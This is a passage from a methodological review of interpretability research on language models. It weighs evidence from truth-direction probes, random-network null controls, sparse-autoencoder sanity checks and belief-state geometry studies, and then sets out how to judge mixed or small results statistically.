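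A probe that separates true statements from false ones may not be detecting truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false sentences above the true ones. These probes seem to detect whether a city and a country go together, even when the sentence is negated. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe also worked on negated sentences.

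Cancellation would produce this reversal, because adding "not" changes neither the subject nor the attribute. Any other mechanism that recognises familiar pairs would produce it too. The later layers are harder to explain with the theory, since it has no step that deals with "not".

These results also make the Llama-3-8B experiment harder to interpret. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12 of their closely related model, a direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't each explained about a third of the truth-related variation. Ravfogel's team steered at layer 11 using only affirmative sentences, so part of what they added may have represented familiar pairings instead of truth.

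The experiments also used sentences about a single relation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that the domain-specific ones steer more effectively. Successful steering on one relation is therefore weak evidence for a single, general truth variable.

### Random networks as null controls

A test can also succeed when no mechanism of any kind is present, as Deutch's team found with a random transformer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. For neural networks, the paper proposes a formal test against copies with random weights. If *k* of *B* random copies score at least as well as the trained model,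 the *p*-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model, using probes for whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies. Another experiment measured how well Pythia-160m's activations predict the latitude and longitude of places. The model's token embeddings, the vectors it starts from, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the difference from the random copies was clear. Unlike a comparison with guessing, the null control showed how much of the result came from the trained layers.

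Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict where the latent was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network apparently preserves enough of its input's structure for the latents to look meaningful.

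Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from random ones with a different measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while most latents in random models kept responding to only one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders may have found learned features in the trained models, but the usual scores couldn't show it.

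Interventions need null controls as well. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers map its activations to the algorithm's variables, usually with a linear map, then change a variable and check that the output changes as the algorithm requires. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed more flexible maps and reached 100% accuracy on this test with randomly weighted language models, which couldn't do the task. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers therefore need to restrict the kind of map they allow before they start, and show that the same kind of map fails on a random network.

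Passing such a control rules out an artifact of the method, but not a rival theory. The early-layer truth probes would probably beat a random network easily, because the trained model has learned which cities and countries go together. Only the negated sentences showed that the probes weren't detecting truth.

### Built networks as positive controls

Sparse autoencoders also do poorly on a positive control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs reconstructed the activations well, explaining 71% of their variance. Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

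If a tool finds 8% of the features that are present and never reports one that is absent, then failing to find a particular feature has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which is almost no evidence that the feature is absent. The recovery rate also depends on the data used in the control. The best design recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so an easy positive control would have made it look far more reliable than it is on realistic data.

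Korznikov and colleagues also ran a null control. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Researchers can't use a tool that fails both kinds of control to determine whether a mechanism is present.

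### A sharper test of cancellation

The Pythia result would be stronger evidence against cancellation if the same measurement had first detected cancellation in a deep network known to use it. The mechanism already varies among small networks. In four of five runs with three layers, the network detected a mismatch at the first attribute, then copied the result to the next subject in a later layer. A measurement at the wrong token or layer could miss the mechanism even in these small networks, and a large model might spread it over many layers. The networks trained on CounterFact could serve as positive controls if researchers first confirmed that normalisation creates their truth signal.

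Researchers could then test the mechanism directly by running a pretrained model on matched true and false statements while making its normalisation step divide by the same length in both cases. If cancellation makes truth readable, the accuracy of a probe on the normalised vectors should fall to chance, as Ravfogel's proof implies for the one-layer model. If the model encodes truth in its residual stream in some other way, fixing the length should make little difference. The researchers would have to choose the layers, the probe and the drop in accuracy that would count as evidence for cancellation before seeing any results. They would also have to fix the length for unrelated distinctions, to check whether the change simply damages every probe.

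Researchers should also test their account of the model on statements unlike those they used to develop it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to match brackets, then simplified the second layer's attention to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Tests of how models encode truth could reasonably start with negated sentences and relations not used to fit the probe.

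## Belief states, from constructed sequences to a pretrained model

Truth is one of many things a model might track as it reads. A more general theory holds that a model trained to predict text maintains probabilities for whatever hidden variables produced the text, and updates them with each token. Researchers have tested this theory on networks ranging from small transformers trained on a three-token language to an unmodified model reading web pages. Tests on ordinary text are more relevant but harder to interpret, because nobody can calculate the probabilities an ideal reader of a web page would assign.

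### One belief update

In a hidden Markov model, the next state and the next token depend only on the current hidden state. Mess3, the hidden Markov model behind the fractal that Shai and colleagues found, has three states and three tokens, and both sets can be labeled A, B and C. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches the resulting state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075.

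Write an ideal observer's belief state, the probabilities of the hidden states, as a row vector *η*. When the observer sees a token *x*, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief state

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in state *i* moves to state *j* and emits *x*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries of the vector, so the denominator is the total probability of *x*.

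Before any tokens arrive, each state has probability 1/3. After the token "A", the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is "B", the belief state updates as follows.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after "A" | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After allowing for a move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the probability of emitting "B" | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
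| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The observer now thinks state B is most likely, but still gives state A a probability of 0.355 because the source rarely changes state. After "BB", the observer would give state B a probability of 0.975. Both sequences end in the same token, so an observer who looked only at the last token would miss this difference.

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. With four states, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the general term for these shapes is a simplex. The observer's belief starts at the centre, and each token moves it to one of three new points. The points for all possible sequences make up the fractal. The theory predicts that a linear map can recover this arrangement from the activations of a network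 trained on the sequences.

### Beliefs or predictions

The fractal alone is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. For this source, the probability of each next token depends only on the belief in the matching state:

$$P(\text{next token is A})=0.114+0.659\,\eta_A$$

The belief states and the next-token predictions therefore have the same shape at different scales. A network trained to predict tokens has to compute these predictions anyway, so the fractal can't show that the network also represents beliefs about hidden states.

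Shai and colleagues also used a source that distinguishes belief states from next-token predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where a cycle starts can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The network kept these states apart, as the theory predicts. Distances between belief states in the network closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

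A linear regression couldn't recover the belief states from any single layer, including the final one, but it could recover them from all the layers together. The theory allows this, since the final layer only needs to represent the next prediction. Failing to find a belief state in one layer of a language model would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

Good prediction doesn't guarantee the linear geometry either. The paper cites a transformer with hand-written weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Training could have produced such a network, so finding the linear geometry is evidence about what training does, at least on sources of this kind.

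The geometry also leaves open how the network computes its beliefs. The update formula works through tokens one at a time, whereas attention combines information from many positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. They found that attention approximates the update by adding a separate correction for each token so far:

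$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big]$$

Here *π* is the starting belief, *z*ₛ is the token at position *s*, and *S*_d is the hidden state at the current position. Older tokens matter less, and with the probabilities used above, each correction is multiplied by 0.85 at every step.

For the sequence "AB", this sum gives 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145, which can't be probabilities because one of them is negative. The exact answer is 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. In the trained networks, the activations after attention formed the fractal this formula predicts, which differs from the fractal of the true belief states. The feed-forward layer then converted it into the correct geometry. These networks computed nearly correct belief states by a method the original theory didn't specify.

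### Many hidden variables at once

Natural text would involve far more than three hidden states. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that even for a realistic board game, the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. They also point out that any set of token sequences can count as the output of a hidden Markov model if the number of states can be infinite. Researchers can therefore refute the theory only by testing its prediction about how a network represents such a source, not by showing that English doesn't come from one.

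*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, suggests one form of compression. The group trained small transformers on five three-state sources running side by side. Each token in the 432-token vocabulary combined the outputs of all five, with no indication of which part came from which source. A single belief state over all combinations of source states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states would need two each, or ten in total.

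The networks learned to represent the belief states for the five sources separately. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, and the belief states for different sources lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Wider networks with room for all 242 dimensions did the same. The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the sources depend on one another, so representing them separately loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and used more only later in training, when the noise was strong enough for the extra dimensions to help.

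This makes it easier to see how a large model could track many variables in a limited space, and the paper calls the extension to larger models plausible. But the data still came from sources designed to separate neatly. Each source's belief state also corresponded exactly to the prediction for its part of the next token, so these experiments, unlike the one with the three-bit source, can't distinguish beliefs from predictions.

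### A planted variable in natural-looking text

In all these experiments, the network had nothing to learn except the hidden sources. Jerpelea planted a hidden variable in natural-looking text, where it was only one of many things to learn. The variable had eight possible values arranged in a ring. At each token, it kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring values, so it held each value for about 20 tokens on average.

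With this method, the ideal beliefs are known even though the text looks natural. Jerpelea could use the model that generated the text to compute how probable each token would have been under each of the eight steering directions, then apply the same kind of update as for Mess3. For this to be exact, earlier steering must affect later tokens only through the visible text, so he recomputed the generating model's internal state at every token without the steering used for earlier ones.

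He fitted a linear probe from the student model's activations to the ideal beliefs on 4,000 documents, then tested it on 1,000 others. At the best layer, the probe explained 49% of the variance in the ideal beliefs. The state it rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which used the writer's probabilities, and 12.5% for guessing.

Much of this success did not depend on the ring. The control student, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any state, reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the same documents. It had learned to recognise the eight directions, which is usually enough to identify the state after several tokens in it. Only the remaining difference of 0.08 in R² is evidence that the main student used the way the variable moves.

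Jerpelea tested this interpretation on the part of each document before the variable first changed. Knowing the ring doesn't help even the ideal observer there, and the two students did equally well. The result is modest, but it supports the theory over the rival explanation that the main student was simply better at recognising the eight directions, since it should then have kept its advantage.

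#### Whether the eight states form a ring

Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states lie on a ring in the student's activations. This is a separate question from how the student represents its beliefs, because the simplex of beliefs has eight corners however the variable moves. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In layers 9 to 11, the averages formed a ring, with the states in the correct order.

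He then realised that the ring might be an artefact. Just after the variable moves from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. Since the previous state is always a neighbour, these traces make the averages for neighbouring states more similar, which can produce a ring even if the model doesn't arrange the states that way. When he used only the text before the first change, the ring was no longer visible.

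A more sensitive search still found one at layer 11, where a circle with the states in their true order explained 38% of the variance among the averages. Jerpelea repeated the fit for all 2,520 ways to arrange eight states around a circle. The true order ranked first, but it ranked near the middle for both control students.

The true order's rank is better evidence than the 38% of variance it explains. Eight averages can vary in seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them, so the fit explains an average of 2/7 of the variance, or about 29%, across all 2,520 orders. The true order explains only nine percentage points more than the average order, but it would rank first by chance only one time in 2,520. Even if layer 11 was chosen because it gave the best result of the student's twelve layers, the chance of the true order ranking first in at least one layer would be at most 12/2,520, or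 about 0.5%.

Jerpelea describes this evidence as correlational because he didn't intervene on the student's activations. He tried only one ring and one writing model, and he accepts that his study shares the main limitation of the earlier ones, because he put the variable into the text himself. The study does remove one reason for doubt, since the network didn't ignore the variable even though it was also learning grammar, facts and style and each token gave so little evidence about the variable. It is still unknown whether ordinary text contains variables that behave like this.

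### Searching Gemma-2-9B for simplexes

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states in an unmodified model reading web text. Nobody knows which hidden variables such text has, so he searched for the shape belief states were expected to form and then tried to work out what it represented.

Levinson started with a public sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. An algorithm grouped latents whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 clusters and once into 768. For each candidate cluster, he calculated the combined contribution of its latents at each token in a sample of web text. He then fitted a neural network that describes each contribution as a weighted mixture of a few extreme points, with weights that add up to one. If a cluster encodes a belief state, the extreme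 points should be the corners of a simplex and the weights should be the model's probabilities.

Thirteen clusters looked like simplexes with at least three corners. He excluded shapes with two corners because they can't be distinguished from an ordinary linear feature. As null controls, he randomly divided the latents into groups of the same sizes as the clusters. Three of these groups passed the same geometric screen.

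The method had worked on a positive control, a small transformer trained on five hidden sources at once. It recovered all five without being given any information about them. The R² averaged 0.61 at the best of the settings tried, with individual scores ranging from 0.31 to 0.89.

#### The test against the best single latent

A cluster can form a triangle without encoding beliefs. Three latents might each respond to a different kind of context, so points from each kind would gather at one corner. Levinson calls this tiling. He reasoned that in a true mixture, position in the triangle should predict the model's output better than a single latent does, while in a tiled cluster the two should predict it equally well.

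For each cluster, he took the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most and predicted their log-probabilities in two ways, from the mixture weights and from each latent separately. He ran this test on points near the corners and again on points in the interior. The table gives the share of the 50 tokens for which the weights explained more variance than the best latent, for the five clusters that passed at least one version of the test. The first part of a cluster's name is the number of clusters in its run.

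| Cluster | Latents | Wins near corners | Wins in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | Not eligible |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | Not eligible |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | Not eligible |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | Not eligible |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Three null clusters | 17, 47, 51 | 0% to 22% | 0% | 0.150 to 0.358 |

Levinson treats the contrast between five of 13 real clusters and none of three null clusters as his central result. But three null clusters are too few to establish a difference. Suppose that five of the 16 clusters would pass and that being real or null made no difference. The probability that all five would be among the real ones is

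$$\frac{\binom{13}{5}}{\binom{16}{5}}=\frac{1287}{4368}\approx0.29$$

With nine null clusters and no passes, the same calculation would give just under 5%. One random division of the latents produced three null clusters, so a few more divisions would probably have produced nine.

The individual *p*-values are far smaller, some below 10⁻¹⁵, but they are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent. All 50 predictions use the same stretches of text, so whatever helps the weights predict one token is likely to help with others. Consistent with this, only one of the 32 win rates for the 16 clusters lies between 25% and 75%. Each cluster is therefore closer to one independent observation than to 50.

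Thirteen real clusters and three random groups passed Levinson's geometric screen. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, real clusters would make up 13 or more of the 16 only about 1% of the time. But the difference may come from how the clusters were chosen. His algorithm chose latents that share a low-dimensional subspace, and the random division didn't, so the real clusters should look more like simple shapes whether or not any of them encodes beliefs.

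#### Problems with the comparison

Two of the three null clusters, with 47 and 51 latents, are also much larger than any of the real candidates, which have between 4 and 26. The best of 51 latents is harder to beat than the best of six, which could explain why the large null clusters failed. Among the real clusters, however, those that passed average 17 latents and those that failed average 14, so small size doesn't seem to explain the passes. Testing null clusters of matching sizes would settle the question.

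A larger problem is that the test favors the mixture weights, because a triangle has two independent coordinates and the test compares them with only one latent. Suppose one latent responds to formal vocabulary and another to the ends of sentences. If they are uncorrelated and explain 24% and 14% of the variation in a token's log-probability, coordinates that capture both would explain 38%. A cluster with these two latents would pass the test, even though formality and sentence position aren't rival hypotheses that the model divides its belief between. The result for 512_229 near its corners is almost exactly the same, with the weights explaining 37.8% and the best latent 24.4%. Comparing the weights with the best pair of latents would have been fairer.

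Similarly, Levinson suggests that the 26 latents in 512_181, the cluster with the clearest advantage, may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of forming one mixture. Attempts to label the cluster's corners gave inconsistent results, so it is unclear what the beliefs would be about.

The paper is inconsistent on two points that affect the count. A caption says that one null cluster passed the interior test, while the text says none did. The table agrees with the text, since the interior *p*-values for null clusters are all 1.00. If the caption were right, the pass rates would be 38% for real clusters and 33% for null ones. An appendix also requires *p* < 0.001 for significance, but the interior result for 512_229 has *p* = 0.003. By that standard, five clusters still pass at least one version, but only 512_181 passes both.

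#### Steering and cluster 768_596

In the last test, Levinson pushed the model's activations towards one corner of a cluster's simplex and let the model continue the text. Another language model then judged whether the continuation matched the description of that corner. This test was only possible for clusters with recognisable descriptions, which eight of the 13 real clusters had.

Cluster 768_596 had the highest steering score, 0.419. The other seven real clusters scored below the best null cluster (0.358), so steering didn't separate real clusters from null ones in general. Levinson instead emphasises that 768_596 is the only cluster with both a predictive advantage and a high steering score, but it was the only one that could have had both, because the other four clusters with a predictive advantage didn't qualify for steering. Even if the two tests were unrelated, it would have had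 a one in eight chance of the highest steering score among the real clusters.

The corners of 768_596 seem to correspond to grammatical third, first and second person. Levinson calls the second-person corner a "phantom vertex" because the judging model recognised its typical text only 6.9% of the time. Yet 8,258 of the 10,536 examples near a corner were near this one, which suggests it is a default. The steering effect came from the other two corners. If only those two are meaningful, the shape is close to a line between first and third person. Levinson had excluded lines from the search because an ordinary linear feature would look the same.

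This cluster also failed the interior version of the test, which he considers more informative. There the weights had an average R² of −0.003, slightly worse than always predicting the mean, while the best latent reached 0.093. A belief state should matter most in the interior, where points represent uncertainty. A model that only switched between first-person and third-person text could produce the result near the corners without representing anything in between.

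Levinson acknowledges most of these limits. He calls the evidence preliminary and says that correlated surface features could explain it, that the effects are modest, and that all the results come from one layer of one model. He argues that confirming that the clusters encode beliefs would require texts in which the hidden variable has a known value. The strength of the evidence from the five passes also depends on how often clusters without belief states would pass, and three null clusters are too few to establish that rate.

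### Ordinary models with a known answer

Researchers can test a pretrained model against a known answer by controlling its input, without changing the model. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) put long sequences from hidden Markov models into the prompts of 12 pretrained models. The models had to learn each source from the prompt alone, and their predictions usually approached those of an ideal observer as the sequence got longer.

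Linear probes on Qwen-3-1.7B's activations recovered the ideal beliefs about a three-state source, including a noisy version of the fractal-like pattern. The researchers then ran the model on one sequence and changed its activations to match the belief state for another. In most layers, this moved the model's prediction towards the one implied by the second belief state, even when they changed only the directions that the probe read. This is much better evidence than Levinson's that an unmodified model can use something like a belief state, because the correct beliefs were known in advance.

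But of the algorithms Dai's team compared, one that predicts from a short window of recent tokens explained the model's predictions better than the exact Bayesian update did. Its quantities had the strongest causal effect on those predictions. The team concluded that the models don't carry out optimal step-by-step inference, even on sources where older tokens would have improved their predictions. A simpler rule that uses only the last token failed on a source that changed slowly and emitted noisy tokens, where changing the rule's quantities had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

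The short-window account may have done better partly because the researchers tested the two accounts differently. They altered next-token scores to test the short-window algorithm and hidden-state probabilities to test the ideal observer. Next-token scores are closer to the output, so changing them should have a more direct effect. The two accounts also overlap, since recent tokens provide most of the evidence about the current state. The sum of corrections that Piotrowski and colleagues found in their small networks is itself a function of recent tokens that gives older ones less weight. Whether the Qwen results confirm the theory therefore depends partly on whether the theory requires the exact update or only an approximation of its result.

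OLMo-2-1B gave a clearer negative result. A probe recovered the ideal beliefs here too, but interventions failed completely, even when Dai and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector at a position with one from a second sequence. At the last layer, such a replacement must reproduce the model's own prediction for the second sequence, so the failure implies that OLMo's predictions didn't follow the beliefs the probe could read. With probes alone, the two models would have looked like equally good support for the theory.

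#### Numbers and stories

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. Its activations for different means lay along a smooth curve, as did those for different spreads. Similar curves appeared in several other models.

The team tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by pushing its last-layer activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The mean moved, but the predicted spread became much too wide. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to its original value. A linear probe can therefore read a belief accurately even when a linear intervention disturbs other parts of it.

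The researchers also tested how the model revises its estimate. They gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. An observer who assumes that the source never changes would average all the numbers, so its estimate would be about 336 after 100 of the new ones. Llama's estimate moved to the new mean much faster, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. This rules out an ideal observer who assumes a fixed source, but not Bayesian updating in general, because an observer who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly.

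In this experiment, however, the belief about the mean and spread is almost the same thing as the prediction for the next number. A model that predicts well must contain that information by its last layer, so finding it there has the same weakness as finding the fractal for Mess3. A test like the three-bit source, where different beliefs imply the same next prediction, would be more informative. Jerpelea regards the study as a single case with a quite different design and doesn't count it as proof of the belief-state theory. Sarfati and colleagues say that extending their results to natural language remains an open problem.

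In *Stories in Space*, a related group, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), tried this with short generated stories. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, from 0 to 10. A linear probe on the activations from before the question predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering along the same kind of direction changed the ratings, and steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger.

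These stories are closer to ordinary text than lists of numbers are, but the study has no independent measure of what the model should believe. It treats the model's own ratings as beliefs. A sadness rating of 7 may describe how sad the story is, rather than a 0.7 probability that the model gives to some hidden state. The probe also predicted ratings for an arbitrary set of concepts almost as well, with an error of 0.11. It therefore seems to detect information the model can use to answer many questions about a story, whether or not the concepts form a structured set of hidden variables.

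Jerpelea proposes a test that combines natural text with a prediction made in advance. Researchers would choose a variable that occurs in real text, perhaps a feature of syntax, and estimate from a training corpus how it changes from token to token. They would then predict how its values should be arranged in the activations of a model such as OLMo. The prediction could easily fail, because nobody would have designed the text or the model to make it true.

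## How to weigh a mixed result

Tests on unmodified models rarely support or contradict a theory entirely. Levinson's search for belief states, Ravfogel's tests of truth encoding and Dai's interventions all look like partial successes, but they concern different claims.

### Four kinds of mixed result

| What is mixed | Example | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Some components pass | 5 of 13 clusters in one layer of Gemma-2-9B | How common the mechanism is inside one model |
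| Some measures pass | Steering towards "true" works, but there is no sign that normalisation creates the truth signal | Whether the model has the whole mechanism or only something that resembles part of it |
| Some models pass | Editing belief states works in Qwen-3-1.7B but not in OLMo-2-1B | How widely ordinary training produces the mechanism |
| The effect is small | A model trained on a planted ring tracks it only slightly better than a control model | How much the mechanism contributes |

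Only the comparison between models bears directly on the general claim. Even if all 13 of Levinson's clusters had passed, they would have been evidence about only one layer of one model.

One clear failure refutes the claim that all language models have a mechanism, and one clear success supports the claim that at least one does, but neither shows whether most do. Suppose someone thinks the share of models with the mechanism is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, then checks one randomly chosen model with a perfectly accurate test. A pass raises the probability that most models have it from 50% to 75%, and a failure lowers it to 25%.

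### When only some measures pass

Counting how many tests a theory passes can be misleading. Suppose a theory passes three tests, each of which it had a 0.95 chance of passing if true and a 0.9 chance if a rival is true. It then fails a fourth, which it had a 0.6 chance of passing if true and a 0.05 chance if the rival is true. The three passes together multiply the theory's odds against the rival by only 1.18, while the failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, so the four results roughly halve the odds.

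A measure that everything passes provides no evidence. In all 13 of Levinson's clusters, different corners went with different predictions for the next token, but this was also true of all three null clusters. An overall rate can also hide differences between categories of tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 38 of 160 tests of how circuits function (24%) were significant after a correction for multiple testing. These included all six tests on random baselines but none of the 20 on circuit quality.

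Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- **Independence:** without the circuit, the rest of the model should perform in a way that is unrelated to how the full model performs.
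- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fraction of tokens that are "x" | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
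| Variable names in code documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects ("John gave an apple to…") | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits did worse in networks that were less purpose-built. Circuit size may explain part of this, because a circuit fails the minimality test if even one of its connections is unnecessary, and larger circuits have more connections that could be.

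The two GPT-2 circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But the circuit for choosing a later year did just as well after the team removed about half of its connections. The results therefore count against the strict claim that exactly these connections carry out the task, but support the weaker claim that they matter much more than most.

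Some of the passes are also weaker evidence than they look. A circuit passes the equivalence test when the researchers detect no difference between it and the model, so it's easy to pass when they have little data. The test allows the circuit to outperform the model on 40% to 60% of inputs. A circuit that outperforms the model on 65% should fail, but with only 20 inputs it would pass more than nine times in ten. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

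### Judging a small effect

A small effect is easier to interpret when compared with the smallest and largest possible effects. Jerpelea's model covered 71% of the distance from guessing to the ideal observer in identifying the planted state, but the control model, which had no exposure to the ring, covered 62%. Tracking the state therefore had a large effect, while learning how it moves added only nine percentage points.

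A mechanism can be real and still leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained. Statistical significance doesn't measure how much the mechanism explains, because with enough data even a tiny effect becomes significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how much of the behaviour the best explanation still gets wrong.

### Five passes in thirteen

For illustration, treat Levinson's 13 clusters as independent. If each one passes with probability *p*, the probability of exactly five passes is

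$$P(5\mid p)=\binom{13}{5}p^5(1-p)^8$$

We can compare three hypotheses. If belief states are common among the clusters, each cluster passes with probability 0.7. If they are partly present, that probability is 0.35. If they are absent, it is 0.1, and every pass is a false positive. A rate of 0.1 is about what we would expect if each of the two versions of the test had a 5% false-positive rate, because a cluster needed to pass only one of them.

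The table starts with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses, then repeats the calculation with a false-positive rate of 0.3.

| Hypothesis | Probability of 5 passes in 13 | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | The same, if the false-positive rate is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (0.7) | 0.014 | 6% | 3% |
| Present in part (0.35) | 0.215 | 92% | 53% |
| Absent (0.1 or 0.3) | 0.0055 or 0.180 | 2% | 44% |

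If the test's false-positive rate is 0.1, five passes are strong evidence that some of the clusters encode belief states, but at a rate of 0.3 they are very weak evidence. A higher false-positive rate also means that a finding of "present in part" implies fewer real belief states. For example, if the test detects 80% of real belief states, a pass rate of 0.35 implies that 36% of the clusters encode one when the false-positive rate is 0.1, but only 10% when it is 0.3.

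We have to rely on the null controls to tell which false-positive rate is right, and there were only three. None passed, but if the false-positive rate were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no passes. Ruling out a rate of 30% at the usual 5% level would take nine null clusters with no passes, and ruling out 10% would take 29.

We can average over all possible rates instead of choosing one, giving more weight to those that better fit the null results. If we start by treating every rate as equally likely, the probability of "absent" is 23% with three clean nulls and would be 0.4% with thirty, even with the same results from the real clusters. How strongly the five passes count against "absent" therefore depends on the controls.

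The 92% figure also depends on assuming a pass rate of 0.35 under "present in part", which is close to the observed rate of 0.38. If every pass rate were equally likely under "present in part", each of the 14 possible counts would have a probability of 1/14, or 0.071. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, the final probability of "present in part" would then be 78%.

#### If the clusters are not independent

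All 13 clusters come from the same layer, autoencoder and text sample. Levinson also clustered the same latents twice, so a cluster from one run can share latents with a cluster from the other. Two of the five clusters that passed, one from each run, had descriptions that mention grammatical person.

A rough rule for *n* observations with an average correlation of *ρ* is that they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

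independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 13 clusters are worth about 3.8. We can scale down the evidence to match by raising each likelihood to the power 3.8/13. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, the probabilities then become 25% for "common", 56% for "present in part" and 19% for "absent". Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a modest one makes a result that looked nearly decisive much less so. Correlation among the null clusters would weaken the controls in the same way.

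### Where a failure might lie

Eight of Levinson's clusters failed, and a supporter of the theory could blame the test. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that this is always possible, because a prediction depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings as well as on the hypothesis. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but as Duhem wrote of the experiment, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

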